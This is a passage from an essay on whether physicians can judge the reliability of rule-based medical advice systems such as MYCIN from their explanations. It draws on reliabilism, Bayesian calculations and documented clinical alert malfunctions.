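Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the fullest defence of trusting a medical program because it is reliable. They apply computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Formanek developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). The theory adapts Goldman's older idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, Peter is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer, even if he can't explain arithmetic.

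The medical version concerns an imaginary system, dose-AI, which calculates doses of chemotherapy. Durán and Jongsma reason as follows:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process.
2. Dose-AI is a reliable process, because most of its results are trustworthy.
3. So medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

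The second step needs evidence, and Durán and Jongsma take over four "reliability indicators" from the earlier paper. Most of them have a counterpart in MYCIN's history:

- *Verification and validation*: comparing the program's results with known solutions and with data from the world. The three evaluations come closest to this, with experts' opinions as the data.
- *Robustness analysis*: checking that results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model, as Clancey and Cooper did when they rounded the certainty factors.
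- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations*: MYCIN had no such history in hospitals.
- *Expert knowledge*: specialists supplied MYCIN's rules.

A physician looking only at MYCIN's explanations would see the product of the fourth and nothing of the first three.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations because, if a second program explains an opaque one, the user has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This argument has little force against MYCIN, which printed its rules from the code it ran. For rule-based systems, the case has to rest on the claim that reliability justifies trust.

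Durán and Jongsma accept evidence of reliability other than test results. They count expert judgement as an indicator and even call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the paper that the theory does not require transparency. *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) again presents the theory as an alternative to transparency. Whether or not the theory requires transparency, a rule trace could add to the evidence for a system's reliability but could not establish it.

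Durán and Jongsma say that physicians should not follow even a reliable system blindly, because a prediction does not settle how to treat the patient. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Two physicians can accept this prediction and still disagree about what to do. One gives antibiotics immediately, to be safe. The other waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. In the reply to their critics, Durán and Jongsma say that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and their quality. An explanation helps with these tasks, which concern one patient at a time.

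In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of this compelling but still saw reasons for fear. Durán and Jongsma conceded to them and another critic that it is still an open question how much weight such systems should have in treatment decisions.

### What a record leaves out

A track record always comes from other patients. In a 1949 passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach explained why this is a difficulty. Finding the probability of a single event requires placing it in a class of similar events, but it belongs to many classes with different probabilities. A newborn with meningitis is a patient with meningitis, a newborn, and a patient at a particular hospital, and a program may have a different success rate for each group. The 2026 paper argues that this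 is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities with a model and no event has a single true probability, but the physician still has to decide which success rate to use.

If a program is right for 90% of 900 adults and 40% of 100 newborns, its overall accuracy is 85%, and a physician on a newborn ward who relied on that figure would be badly misled. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make this point about averages in general and ask for results broken down by subgroup. Yu and colleagues had only ten patients, too few to break down this way.

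Splitting a system's performance record into ever smaller groups of patients doesn't show how reliable the system is for an individual patient. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) discusses systems that put a patient in a diagnostic category and use the category's known risk as the patient's own. Everyone in the category gets the same estimate, although their real risks differ. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) makes a similar point about well-calibrated models, whose predicted risks match what happens in groups of patients. Good calibration doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is for any one patient.

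This objection holds against using a success rate to judge one prescription, but not against using it to measure reliability. A physician who knows that a program is right 85% of the time still needs to look for signs that it is wrong about today's patient, and the explanation is one place to look.

To show reliability, a system must also have been tested on the task it will be used for. Researchers trained a program to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it rated people with asthma as less likely to die than others. That was correct under normal care, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A physician who used the predictions to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger.

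Performance records also go out of date. Yu and colleagues list MYCIN's frequent additions and modifications among its strengths, because they kept its advice current. But each change also produced a version that nobody had evaluated. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, new rules can interact with old ones in unexpected ways and spoil advice on cases that the program used to handle well. The chapter recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after each revision. This checks whether the program still handles those cases well, but it can't show how the new rules will perform on new patients.

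A system may also be reliable only locally, as Durán (2025) concludes in *Beyond transparency* from the case of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Watson had been a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local clinicians. The comparison can't show whether Watson or the clinicians were right when they differed, but a Danish physician would have been unwise to rely on the American record.

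Durán also objects to trusting results alone. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a program on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. By Durán's account, it was right about 95% of the time. He denies that this justified believing that a person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that a face doesn't show. He argues that accuracy on a test set is only one indicator of reliability, and that a reliable system must also fit what is known about its subject.

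Someone who trusts only testing could answer that the program needed a better test, and Durán himself wonders whether the 95% would hold on a larger and more varied set of photographs. But knowing what the program was looking at gave the reason to doubt the result, just as an explanation could have exposed the problem with the Mount Sinai X-ray model.

Durán also separates reliability from the record that is evidence for it. A reliable system is one that *would* usually give good results over a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A new program could therefore be highly reliable before anyone had tested it, though the physician wouldn't be in a position to know.

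Ferrario and colleagues, whose theory explicitly includes rule-based inference, assess the physician and the program together, because in practice a physician reads the advice and then decides. The two together may do better or worse than either alone. Ferrario and colleagues also stress that such a result becomes available only after the correct answers are known, so a physician cannot use it during a consultation to decide whether to follow the program this time. The meningitis study tested MYCIN and the faculty specialists separately. Nobody measured how the intended user, a physician with no specialist to call, would have prescribed after seeing the program's advice and explanations.

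## How much one sound explanation says about the system

The three views differ first on what a physician may conclude when she finds no fault in an explanation. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought that a few such readings would make users trust the program more. Someone who trusts only testing would tell her to ignore them. Either response could be reasonable, depending on how often she would recognize the program's mistakes.

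### The explanation as a diagnostic test

Reading an explanation can work like a diagnostic test that sorts advice into probably wrong and probably right, though it will get some of it wrong. The test is positive if the physician finds a fault and negative if the explanation looks sound. Recent work on AI takes a similar approach. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues of trouble and may miss them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers, measures oversight by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

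The meaning of a test result depends on how likely the condition was beforehand. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, imagines two men with the same positive blood test for prostate cancer. The test detects 72% of cancers and is negative in 93% of men without cancer. For an 80-year-old whose chance of cancer was already about 80%, the positive result raises that chance to about 98%. For a 25-year-old whose chance was 0.5%, the result raises it to less than 5%.

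To find how often sound-looking advice is right, one counts the right recommendations that look sound and divides by all the recommendations that look sound. This is Bayes' rule. In symbols:

P(right | looks sound) = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Here r is the system's reliability, a is the share of its right advice that looks sound to this physician, and b is the share of its wrong advice that looks sound to her. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same formula for the probability that a patient with a negative test is healthy.

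The three programs below are invented. In each, correct advice looks sound 95% of the time rather than always, because even a good reader will sometimes object to a good recommendation.

| Invented program | Right overall | Wrong advice that looks sound | Sound-looking, per 1,000 recommendations | Of these, right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 915 | 855 | 93.4% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 810 | 570 | 70.4% |
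| C | 60% | 10% | 610 | 570 | 93.4% |

Of 1,000 recommendations from Program A, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The explanations look sound for 855 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones, or 915 in all. Program B makes four times as many mistakes, and they are just as hard to spot. A physician who sees only one sound-looking explanation can't tell which program produced it.

Program C is as unreliable as B, yet its sound-looking advice is right as often as A's. A sound-looking explanation multiplies the odds that the advice is right by a/b. For Program A, the odds rise modestly, from 9 to 1 to 14.25 to 1. For Program C, they rise from 1.5 to 1 to the same 14.25 to 1, because the physician spots nine out of ten of its wrong recommendations. An explanation can therefore substitute for a track record only to the extent that the physician can recognize wrong advice from its explanation.

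If the explanations for right and wrong advice look equally sound, they don't change the odds that the advice is right. The imaginary one-rule gentamicin program gives the same explanation for its 82 successes and its 18 failures, so a physician who approves of the rule still has an 82% chance of being right with any one patient.

Finding a fault in an explanation can also mislead a physician. Of Program A's 1,000 recommendations, 85 look unsound, but 45 of those are right. A physician who rejected all 85 would discard 45 right recommendations along with 40 wrong ones.

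### From the advice to the program

A physician could reasonably follow Program C whenever its explanation looked sound, even though the program is wrong 40% of the time. She could estimate its overall accuracy from the share of its explanations that look sound, which is 61%, very close to the true 60%. For Program B, the same method would give 81%, which is much higher than its true accuracy.

Epidemiologists correct for this problem with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which estimates the true rate of a disease from the results of an imperfect test. Here it becomes r = (s − b)/(a − b), where s is the share of explanations that look sound. If Program B's reader knew that 60% of its wrong advice looked sound to her, she would get (0.81 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60), or 60%, the correct figure. If she believed only 10% did, she would get about 84%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*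 notes that the formula fails when a positive result is equally likely for true cases and non-cases, because it then divides by zero.

A physician can't measure b, the share of wrong advice that looks sound to her, because she has no collection of advice that she knows to be wrong. Without b, she can conclude from Program B's 81% only that the program is right no more than about 85% of the time (0.81/0.95), and she can't set a lower limit. Reading explanations can therefore show that a program is poor, but it can't show that one is good unless the reader knows how many errors she misses.

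A value of b from one hospital might not hold at another either. Habibzadeh notes that a test's measured error rates vary with the patients chosen, although in theory they should stay fixed. Mistakes about common infections are probably easier to spot than mistakes about rare ones.

### What a run of good cases is worth

Buchanan and Shortliffe had several test cases in mind. Reading the explanations across cases is an informal test of the program, and the number of cases limits what a reader can conclude from it.

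Suppose first that the physician can establish that ten recommendations in a row were right, perhaps because the laboratory later confirmed each drug. If the program is wrong with probability e each time, the chance of ten successes is (1 − e)^10. This falls to 5% when e is about 26%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the error rate. The bound is 45% after five successes and 9.5% after thirty.

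Drug regulators face the same problem when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. They use the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound on the side effect's rate at 3 divided by the number of patients. For thirty patients it gives 10%, close to the exact figure. The rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

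A physician who only reads explanations is in a weaker position because some errors get past her. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a reader misses half of all errors, her run of sound-looking cases limits only the half she can see, and she must double the bounds:

| Cases in a row without a fault | Reader catches every error | Reader misses half | Reader misses 90% |
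|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | no useful bound |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 95% |

These bounds assume that the cases are representative of the patients she will use the program for. If only three of her thirty patients were newborns, the bound for newborns is 63%, even if she misses no errors.

The cases must also be independent. Thirty patients with the same infection may all get advice from the same few rules, so reading their thirty explanations may amount to far fewer than thirty tests. Checking a rule once shows what advice it will produce for later patients, but not how often that advice will succeed.

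A run of ten sound-looking explanations is still some evidence of reliability. Program A would produce such a run about 41% of the time, Program B about 12%, and Program C less than 1%. The run therefore favours A over B by more than three to one, and a physician who had thought those two equally likely should now lean towards A, though not very heavily. The run is stronger evidence if the physician is good at spotting errors.

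### Fok and Weld's argument

In *In Search of Verifiability*, the computer scientists Fok and Weld (2023) draw on experiments to make a similar argument, that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their standard of success is complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone.

One example is a program that says a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the program draws the path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which is easier than finding a path. This check can confirm the program's answer but can't refute it, because another path may exist even if the one drawn is wrong.

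Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. In five, the explanation let the person verify the system's recommendation, and the person and system together did better than either alone. The tasks included mazes and trivia questions. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. In 21 of those, including an experiment on treating sepsis, the pair failed to do better than both the person alone and the system alone. In the remaining three, the pair succeeded, but it also succeeded when the person saw only the system's recommendation and a confidence score.

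The split is very clean, but it would be more convincing if someone had sorted the explanations before knowing the results, because whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement.

They give two reasons why explanations so often fail. A system can give a wrong answer for a plausible reason, so the user doesn't notice the error. It can also give a correct answer for a bad reason, and the user may then reject the answer, as with Program A's 45. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

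Fok and Weld think that for a single decision it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful, because a made-up argument that the user can check is more useful than a true account of the system's reasoning that she can't. But they accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system, predict how it will do on new cases and build up a better picture of its abilities over time. Judging reliability is closer to these uses than to making a single decision, so their theory counts less against rule traces like MYCIN's than it first appears to.

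### Grading reliance by outcome or by strategy

People often call a physician's reliance appropriate if she accepts advice that is right and rejects advice that is wrong. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object to it. Suppose a program predicts that two borrowers with identical loan applications will both repay, but one defaults. Judged by outcome, it was appropriate to follow the program for the borrower who repaid and inappropriate for the one who defaulted, though nobody could have told the two apart.

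They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate if the person follows the system whenever it is *expected* to do better than she would. Suppose a program is right 82% of the time and a physician has nothing better to go on. If she gives gentamicin on its advice and her patient turns out to have a resistant strain, she has made no mistake.

This is fairer to the physician, but it requires a number that she doesn't have. If she would be right 80% of the time on her own, she should follow sound-looking advice from Program A (93.4%) but not from Program B (70.4%). Fok and Weld list past performance first among the possible bases for her expectation. Ferrario and colleagues also accept past cases of complementary performance as evidence about future ones.

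Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, extend the criticism of outcome grading by separating two kinds of loss. One comes from following a system too often or too rarely. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The difference is easy to miss in the usual score for appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved that score because people followed right advice more often, but people overrode wrong advice no more often than before.

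### A rule to look up and a rule to wait for

Some of MYCIN's rules are much easier for a physician to verify at the bedside than others. Rule 145, in Shortliffe's account of the program, excludes five drugs, including clindamycin, if the patient has meningitis. The physician knows the drug under consideration and the working diagnosis, and if the rule were wrong about clindamycin, she could find out from a drug reference in a few minutes. In the terms used above, b is small. As with the maze, though, the check works in only one direction. Showing that clindamycin is a bad choice doesn't show that the drug MYCIN recommends is a good one.

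Rule 037 concludes from the stain, the shape and the response to oxygen that an organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The physician can confirm these findings with the laboratory and can read in a textbook that the family has these features. But she can't tell whether *this* organism belongs to the family until the laboratory identifies it a day or two later, and she has to choose a drug before then. *Pseudomonas*, which is outside the family, is also an aerobic gram-negative rod. If the patient has *Pseudomonas*, the physician will read the same explanation, with the same certainty factor of 0.8.

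Psychologists who study groups have a name for what Rule 037 lacks. A solution is *demonstrable* if one member who has it can convince the others that it is correct. Fok and Weld take over four conditions for this from work by Laughlin and Adamopoulos (1980):

- The group shares a language or a system of concepts.
- It has enough information to solve the problem.
- Members who can't find the solution know enough to recognise it.
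- The member who has found it has the ability, the motivation and the time to show the others.

MYCIN met the first condition reasonably well, since its rules used ordinary medical terms. It often failed the second because it was meant to give advice before the culture results were in. The third is doubtful for physicians who had no specialist to call. Where even specialists disagree about the treatment, as they did in the meningitis study, there may be no answer that can be shown to be correct.

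### Replies since 2023

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the facts of the case and the system's recommendation. The program computes the explanation from those two things, so the explanation can contain no more information about the patient than they do. If explanations help people, it must be because people don't get everything out of the facts by themselves.

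They conclude that Fok and Weld ask for the wrong thing. An explanation can be useful without revealing the answer if it prompts someone to make better use of what she already knows. Knowing the system's overall accuracy doesn't help a physician verify its advice about today's patient, but if the accuracy is low, she may rely more on her own examination. In their reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that had influenced the system improved people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, although Fok and Weld count such highlighting as unverifiable. But highlighting random words improved it by about 7 points, which means that much of the benefit can't have come from the explanation's content.

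The proof undermines rule traces less than it appears to, because its ideal reasoner already knows how facts, recommendations and correct answers are related across all cases, which amounts to having a complete track record. A physician who has never used the program doesn't know this, and its rules may be new to her. The reply is right that explanations can help without verification, but it doesn't show how a physician could estimate a success rate from an explanation, and its own example of a more useful signal is an accuracy figure.

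Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured verifiability in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a reader who accepts everything gets 50% even if the system is right nine times in ten. They tested seven language models on mathematics and factual questions, mostly with other language models as the readers. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, because readers found their wrong answers harder to recognise. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style didn't reliably help, but adding the results of an outside fact-check did on the factual questions, which fits Fok and Weld's view. In a small check, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one.

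The result may not carry over directly to MYCIN, because language models write their own justifications, whereas MYCIN printed its rules. But there is reason to expect something similar in a rule-based system whose builders use its explanations to debug it, as MYCIN's did. Suppose experts read Program C's explanations and fix every error whose explanation looks wrong, without causing new ones. This removes 360 of its 400 errors per 1,000 recommendations, and the remaining 40 all have explanations that look sound. The program is now right 96% of the time overall and 95.8% of the time when its explanation looks sound, so a physician who finds no fault in an explanation has no more reason to trust the advice than before reading it.

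## Which faults show in an explanation and which do not

The more of a program's errors a physician would notice, the more she can learn from an explanation that looks sound. Some faults are obvious to anyone who reads a rule trace, but others do not appear in it.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a missing rule

The best evidence that faults do show comes from TEIRESIAS, a program that Randall Davis wrote to help medical experts correct MYCIN's rules. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, prints a session from December 1975. MYCIN has just considered a patient with a bloodstream infection and listed two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. TEIRESIAS asks whether the list is right. The expert answers that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* are missing. The session then runs as follows:

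1. TEIRESIAS prints Rule 184, the source of *Pseudomonas*. If the category of the organism (its bacterial family) is not known, and the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, there is weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*. The expert approves the rule but objects that its first condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have known that the category was Enterobacteriaceae.
2. TEIRESIAS prints two rules that could have established this category and marks the condition that failed in each. Rule 116 applies only if the gram stain is unknown, and Rule 050 only if the patient caught the infection in hospital. The expert approves both rules and agrees that neither fits this patient.
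3. A rule must therefore be missing, and the expert types one in. If the patient has a primary bloodstream infection and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS points out that similar rules usually mention where the organism entered the body, and the expert agrees to add the digestive tract.
4. TEIRESIAS reruns the case, and MYCIN lists *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, as the expert wanted.

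One new rule removed three errors by letting MYCIN infer the category. Rule 184 then no longer applied, and another rule that had failed without the category supplied the two missing organisms. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a longer treatment of the same example, reports that the expert had also found the problem himself with the explanation commands, without guidance from TEIRESIAS.

This result is impressive, since a missing rule seems like the hardest fault to see, but it was staged. Davis chose a rule whose removal would show off many of TEIRESIAS's features and deleted it before the session. The program's record of the new rule lists "Dr. Davis" as its author, so he also seems to have been the person who found the gap.

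Even apart from the staging, the expert gave the right answer before he had seen any rules. He needed that answer at the next step too, because he found nothing medically wrong with Rule 184 and objected only because he knew what the category should have been. A physician who didn't know would read the same correct rule, satisfied by the same facts, with the accurate label "weakly suggestive evidence" below it. She would probably take "the category is not known" for an ordinary gap in the laboratory results.

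TEIRESIAS also has an option for experts who are sure a result is wrong but can't find an error in the reasoning. Davis meant it as a last resort for bugs in the rule interpreter, which he otherwise assumed to be sound. But an expert reviewing the one-rule gentamicin program would need this option for all 18 of its failures, even though the interpreter would have no bug.

### Other faults in the facts and the rules

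Seven kinds of fault can make a rule-based system unreliable: a missing rule, a wrong rule, a wrong fact about the patient, a badly set certainty factor, rules that interact badly, a patient outside the system's scope, and a rule that fails to run. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) provides many real examples. It classifies 68 cases from 14 US healthcare sites in which an alert did not work as designed or expected.

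Wrong facts are the easiest faults to catch, because the physician can trace each one with HOW and compare it with the patient. She can catch some technical faults the same way. In one case, a record system switched its stored weights from pounds to kilograms, and rules that used weight began to misfire. If an explanation gave a 70-kilogram adult's weight as 70 pounds, anyone who had met the patient would see the mistake. A gram stain that the laboratory had misread would be harder to catch, because the laboratory's report would agree with the explanation.

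A clinician can spot a wrong rule if the system prints it and the clinician knows enough to recognize the error. At one medical center, an analyst entered the wrong lower age limit in an alert for young women due for chlamydia screening, an error like typing 10 instead of 16. MYCIN would have printed the wrong limit, but a hospital alert may not, because its text can differ from its logic. One alert's stated reason was that coronary artery disease was on the patient's problem list (the record's list of current conditions), but it also fired for patients with no such entry who had once had a visit for the disease. Printing the rule doesn't help when the whole profession shares the error, as surgeons once did about radical mastectomy.

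The explanation shows a badly set certainty factor, but the physician has nothing to compare it with. Rule 184's factor of 0.3 was just enough to put *Pseudomonas* above the 0.2 that a hypothesis needed to count. If the rule's author had chosen 0.1, the organism would never have appeared on the list. The printed rule does not help a reader decide between the two numbers, although Clancey and Cooper's rounding test suggests that an error of this size would seldom have changed the treatment.

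When rules interact badly, every rule in the explanation can still be correct, as in Heckerman's burglar alarm example. In the TEIRESIAS session, deleting another rule was enough to make Rule 184 produce a wrong conclusion, because Rule 184 applies only while the category is unknown. Rules in hospital systems also interact because they share parts. At one site, several rules used the same list of codes for coronary artery disease. An engineer changed the list to fix one rule and broke another without realising that it used the list. A physician reading the broken rule would still have seen the words "coronary artery disease".

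A rule-based system can give a normal-looking explanation for a patient outside its scope. MYCIN did not consider fungi at first, so a consultation about a fungal infection would have consisted of sensible questions and sound rules about bacteria. WHY and HOW answers don't show where the knowledge base ends. A physician could notice that the explanation never mentioned fungi only if she already had them in mind.

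The remaining fault is a rule that doesn't run when it should. A physician could at least ask MYCIN why it had not reached a conclusion. Most hospital alerts have no such command, and their failures show how much it matters.

### Four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had built its own record system, so the team could read the source code and the logs of every alert. For each fault, they used the trend from normal periods, allowing for weekends, to estimate how many alerts should have fired, and compared this with the number that did.

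| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed, but the rule kept the old one | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | The alert failed during a demonstration |
| Lead test for 2-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | The team graphed past firing rates |
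| All reminders in the system | A software upgrade changed how the reminder code ran | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users complained at once |
| Antiplatelet drug (such as aspirin) for coronary artery disease | An outside drug-classification service failed after a reboot | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost at once |

The same alert can fire several times for one patient, so these faults affected fewer patients than the counts suggest.

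The upgrade had obviously gone wrong, even without an explanation, because the record of a healthy 2-month-old boy filled up with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. The antiplatelet alert was also easy to reject, since it recommended aspirin to patients who were already taking it. The alert's reason, that no antiplatelet drug was on record, exposed the fault because a physician could check it against the medication list in seconds. Finding the cause took weeks. The rule was correct, but the service that sorted drugs into classes had begun to return an empty class for antiplatelet drugs.

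The amiodarone alert's failure was much harder to notice. Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms and often disturbs the thyroid, so the alert suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test within the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code and still got alerts. New patients had the new code and got none, but they weren't due for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year, so the error had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 Adam Wright tried to show the alert to people evaluating the system, and it did not appear for his test patients. The hospital fixed the alert the next day.

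Over those three years the alert fired 23,519 times, when it should have fired about 33,293 times. A physician could have checked the reason for every alert she saw and found each one correct, because each patient had been on amiodarone for a year without a recent test. But she could not have learned from those alerts that about three in ten of the expected alerts were missing.

Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, so the loss of the lead alert mattered. The two stray conditions, on the child's sex and smoking status, had no values to match, so the system always counted them as false. A MYCIN-style trace would have made the fault obvious, since it would have shown the alert failing on the smoking status of a 2-year-old. But a trace helps only if someone thinks to look at it. Wright and colleagues had trouble reconstructing the fault. The hand-kept change log listed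 no edits since 2006, the automatic log was defective, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had been. By then someone had removed the conditions, again without recording it.

Physicians missed both silent faults because they could ask WHY or HOW only about an alert that had appeared. Letting them ask why no alert had appeared would hardly have helped, because a physician would think to ask only if she already had her patient's thyroid in mind, and then she wouldn't need the alert.

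### How often alerts fail, and who notices

Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, who run clinical software at healthcare organisations, to find out whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction, and 11 saw four or more a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six had found any by reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. None was totally confident that the organisation's procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached a user.

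The officers answered an email to a professional mailing list, so those who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. But the two who reported none may have failed to detect theirs. The survey shows that the problem extends beyond one hospital's in-house system, but 93% is a poor estimate of how common it is.

The 68 cases that Wright and colleagues classified in 2018 give more detail:

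| Effect of the fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Alert fired when it should not | 33 |
| Alert did not fire when it should | 18 |
| Alert fired correctly but showed the wrong text or action | 14 |
| Alert slowed down the record system | 3 |

These cases don't establish that false alarms are nearly twice as common as silent failures, because most of them came from interviews and surveys, which can collect only the faults that people already know about. Users had reported 37 of the 68, and they are much more likely to report an alert that shouldn't appear than the absence of one that should. The team also looked for unknown faults in the firing records of four organisations and in the comments users typed when they overrode alerts at one site.

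Of the 68 faults, 37 had been present since the alert went live. Mistakes in designing or building the rule caused 25, and an expert reading the rule might catch these. Another 37 came from new or changed codes and values, defects in the record software, failures while moving rules between computer systems, and breakdowns in outside services. In many of these cases, the rule reads as its author intended, so a physician's approval of it doesn't show whether the fault is present.

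*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which a system did not properly account for how the patient was taking a drug. The cases come close to a controlled comparison, because similar mistakes led to false alarms in some and no alert in others. Cyclosporine, for example, prevents organ rejection when a patient takes it by mouth, and physicians then have to monitor its level in the blood. It also comes as eye drops for dry eyes, which need no such monitoring. One alert recommended blood tests for patients using the drops. Users overrode it with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the organisation corrected the rule.

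Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, and in 2021 US regulators approved a nasal spray of the same drug for dry eyes. At one organisation, an alert was supposed to suggest treatment for smokers who weren't on any drug to help them quit. When the spray entered the drug database, the system automatically counted it as a drug for quitting smoking, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. No user complained. One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check. Several organisations had a similar fault with timolol, a beta-blocker used in eye drops for glaucoma. Their systems counted the drops as beta-blocker treatment and suppressed alerts recommending a beta-blocker for patients with heart disease.

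More recent cases fit the pattern. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes a new alert at an organisation with well-established procedures for designing and approving alerts. The alert fired 1,866 times in five days, users dismissed it 91% of the time, and the organisation withdrew it within 10 days. By contrast, the lead alert at the Brigham had not fired for 850 days.

### Counting alerts to find the silent ones

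Someone who tracks how often alerts fire can notice that one has stopped, which no single physician would. After the amiodarone discovery, the Brigham team graphed the daily firings of all 201 of its active alerts and looked for odd patterns. The gap in the lead alert's firings was immediately obvious, partly because the matching alerts for children aged 1, 3 and 4 had kept firing as usual.

Software can continuously monitor how often an alert fires. At one of the hospitals in the 2018 collection, an outside service judged whether physicians' orders for scans were appropriate. A faulty connection blocked its results for four days, during which no alerts appeared and nobody complained. An automated monitor detected the fault because the alert had gone from firing more than 1,000 times a day to not firing at all.

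The method works best on sudden changes. It would have had difficulty detecting the failure of the amiodarone alert, which fired less and less over years. It is weaker still for a rule that was wrong from its first day, because there is no normal period to compare it with. For example, one new alert was meant to suggest pneumococcal vaccination for adults but fired only for children, and its daily count might have looked steady.

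A change in the count doesn't always mean a fault, either. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system. One alert warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, and in April 2023 staff suddenly began overriding it much more often. The technical group found no error in its logic. The rise came around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. The dashboards showed that something had changed, but the team had to interview people to find out why. The screening also covered only alerts that staff had seen and overridden, so it could not have found one that never appeared.

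Finding a rule that has always been wrong usually requires comparing its alerts with patients' records. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) did this for a single alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Researchers were testing the alert in a randomised trial and giving it more attention than most alerts get, and they still found eight malfunctions. Most came from mistakes in design or construction, and the team traced them mainly through clinicians' feedback and a review of patients' charts.

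Some hospitals lack the resources for this much checking. Circle Informatics' *best practices for preventing cds malfunctions* (2018) summarises a study in which experts identified 47 practices for preventing faulty alerts. It describes the full set as an ideal that many organisations lack the staff and money to reach. The most robust methods require a data warehouse (a central store of records from across the organisation). A physician looking at a single alert usually cannot know whether her hospital has such a warehouse or whether anyone is watching the counts.

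## Whether clinicians catch wrong advice when it is explained

An explanation exposes a fault only if the reader notices the fault and acts on it. A physician can't measure how much of a program's wrong advice looks sound to her (b in the earlier formula), but researchers can approximate it by planting wrong advice and counting how often people follow it.

### If-then explanations of insulin advice

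Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of rule explanations in *Evaluating XAI*. They invented a system that tells people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. The participants were healthy Dutch adults, none of them clinicians, who imagined having diabetes. The study did not use real patients because they differ in what they know about the disease and have misconceptions about it.

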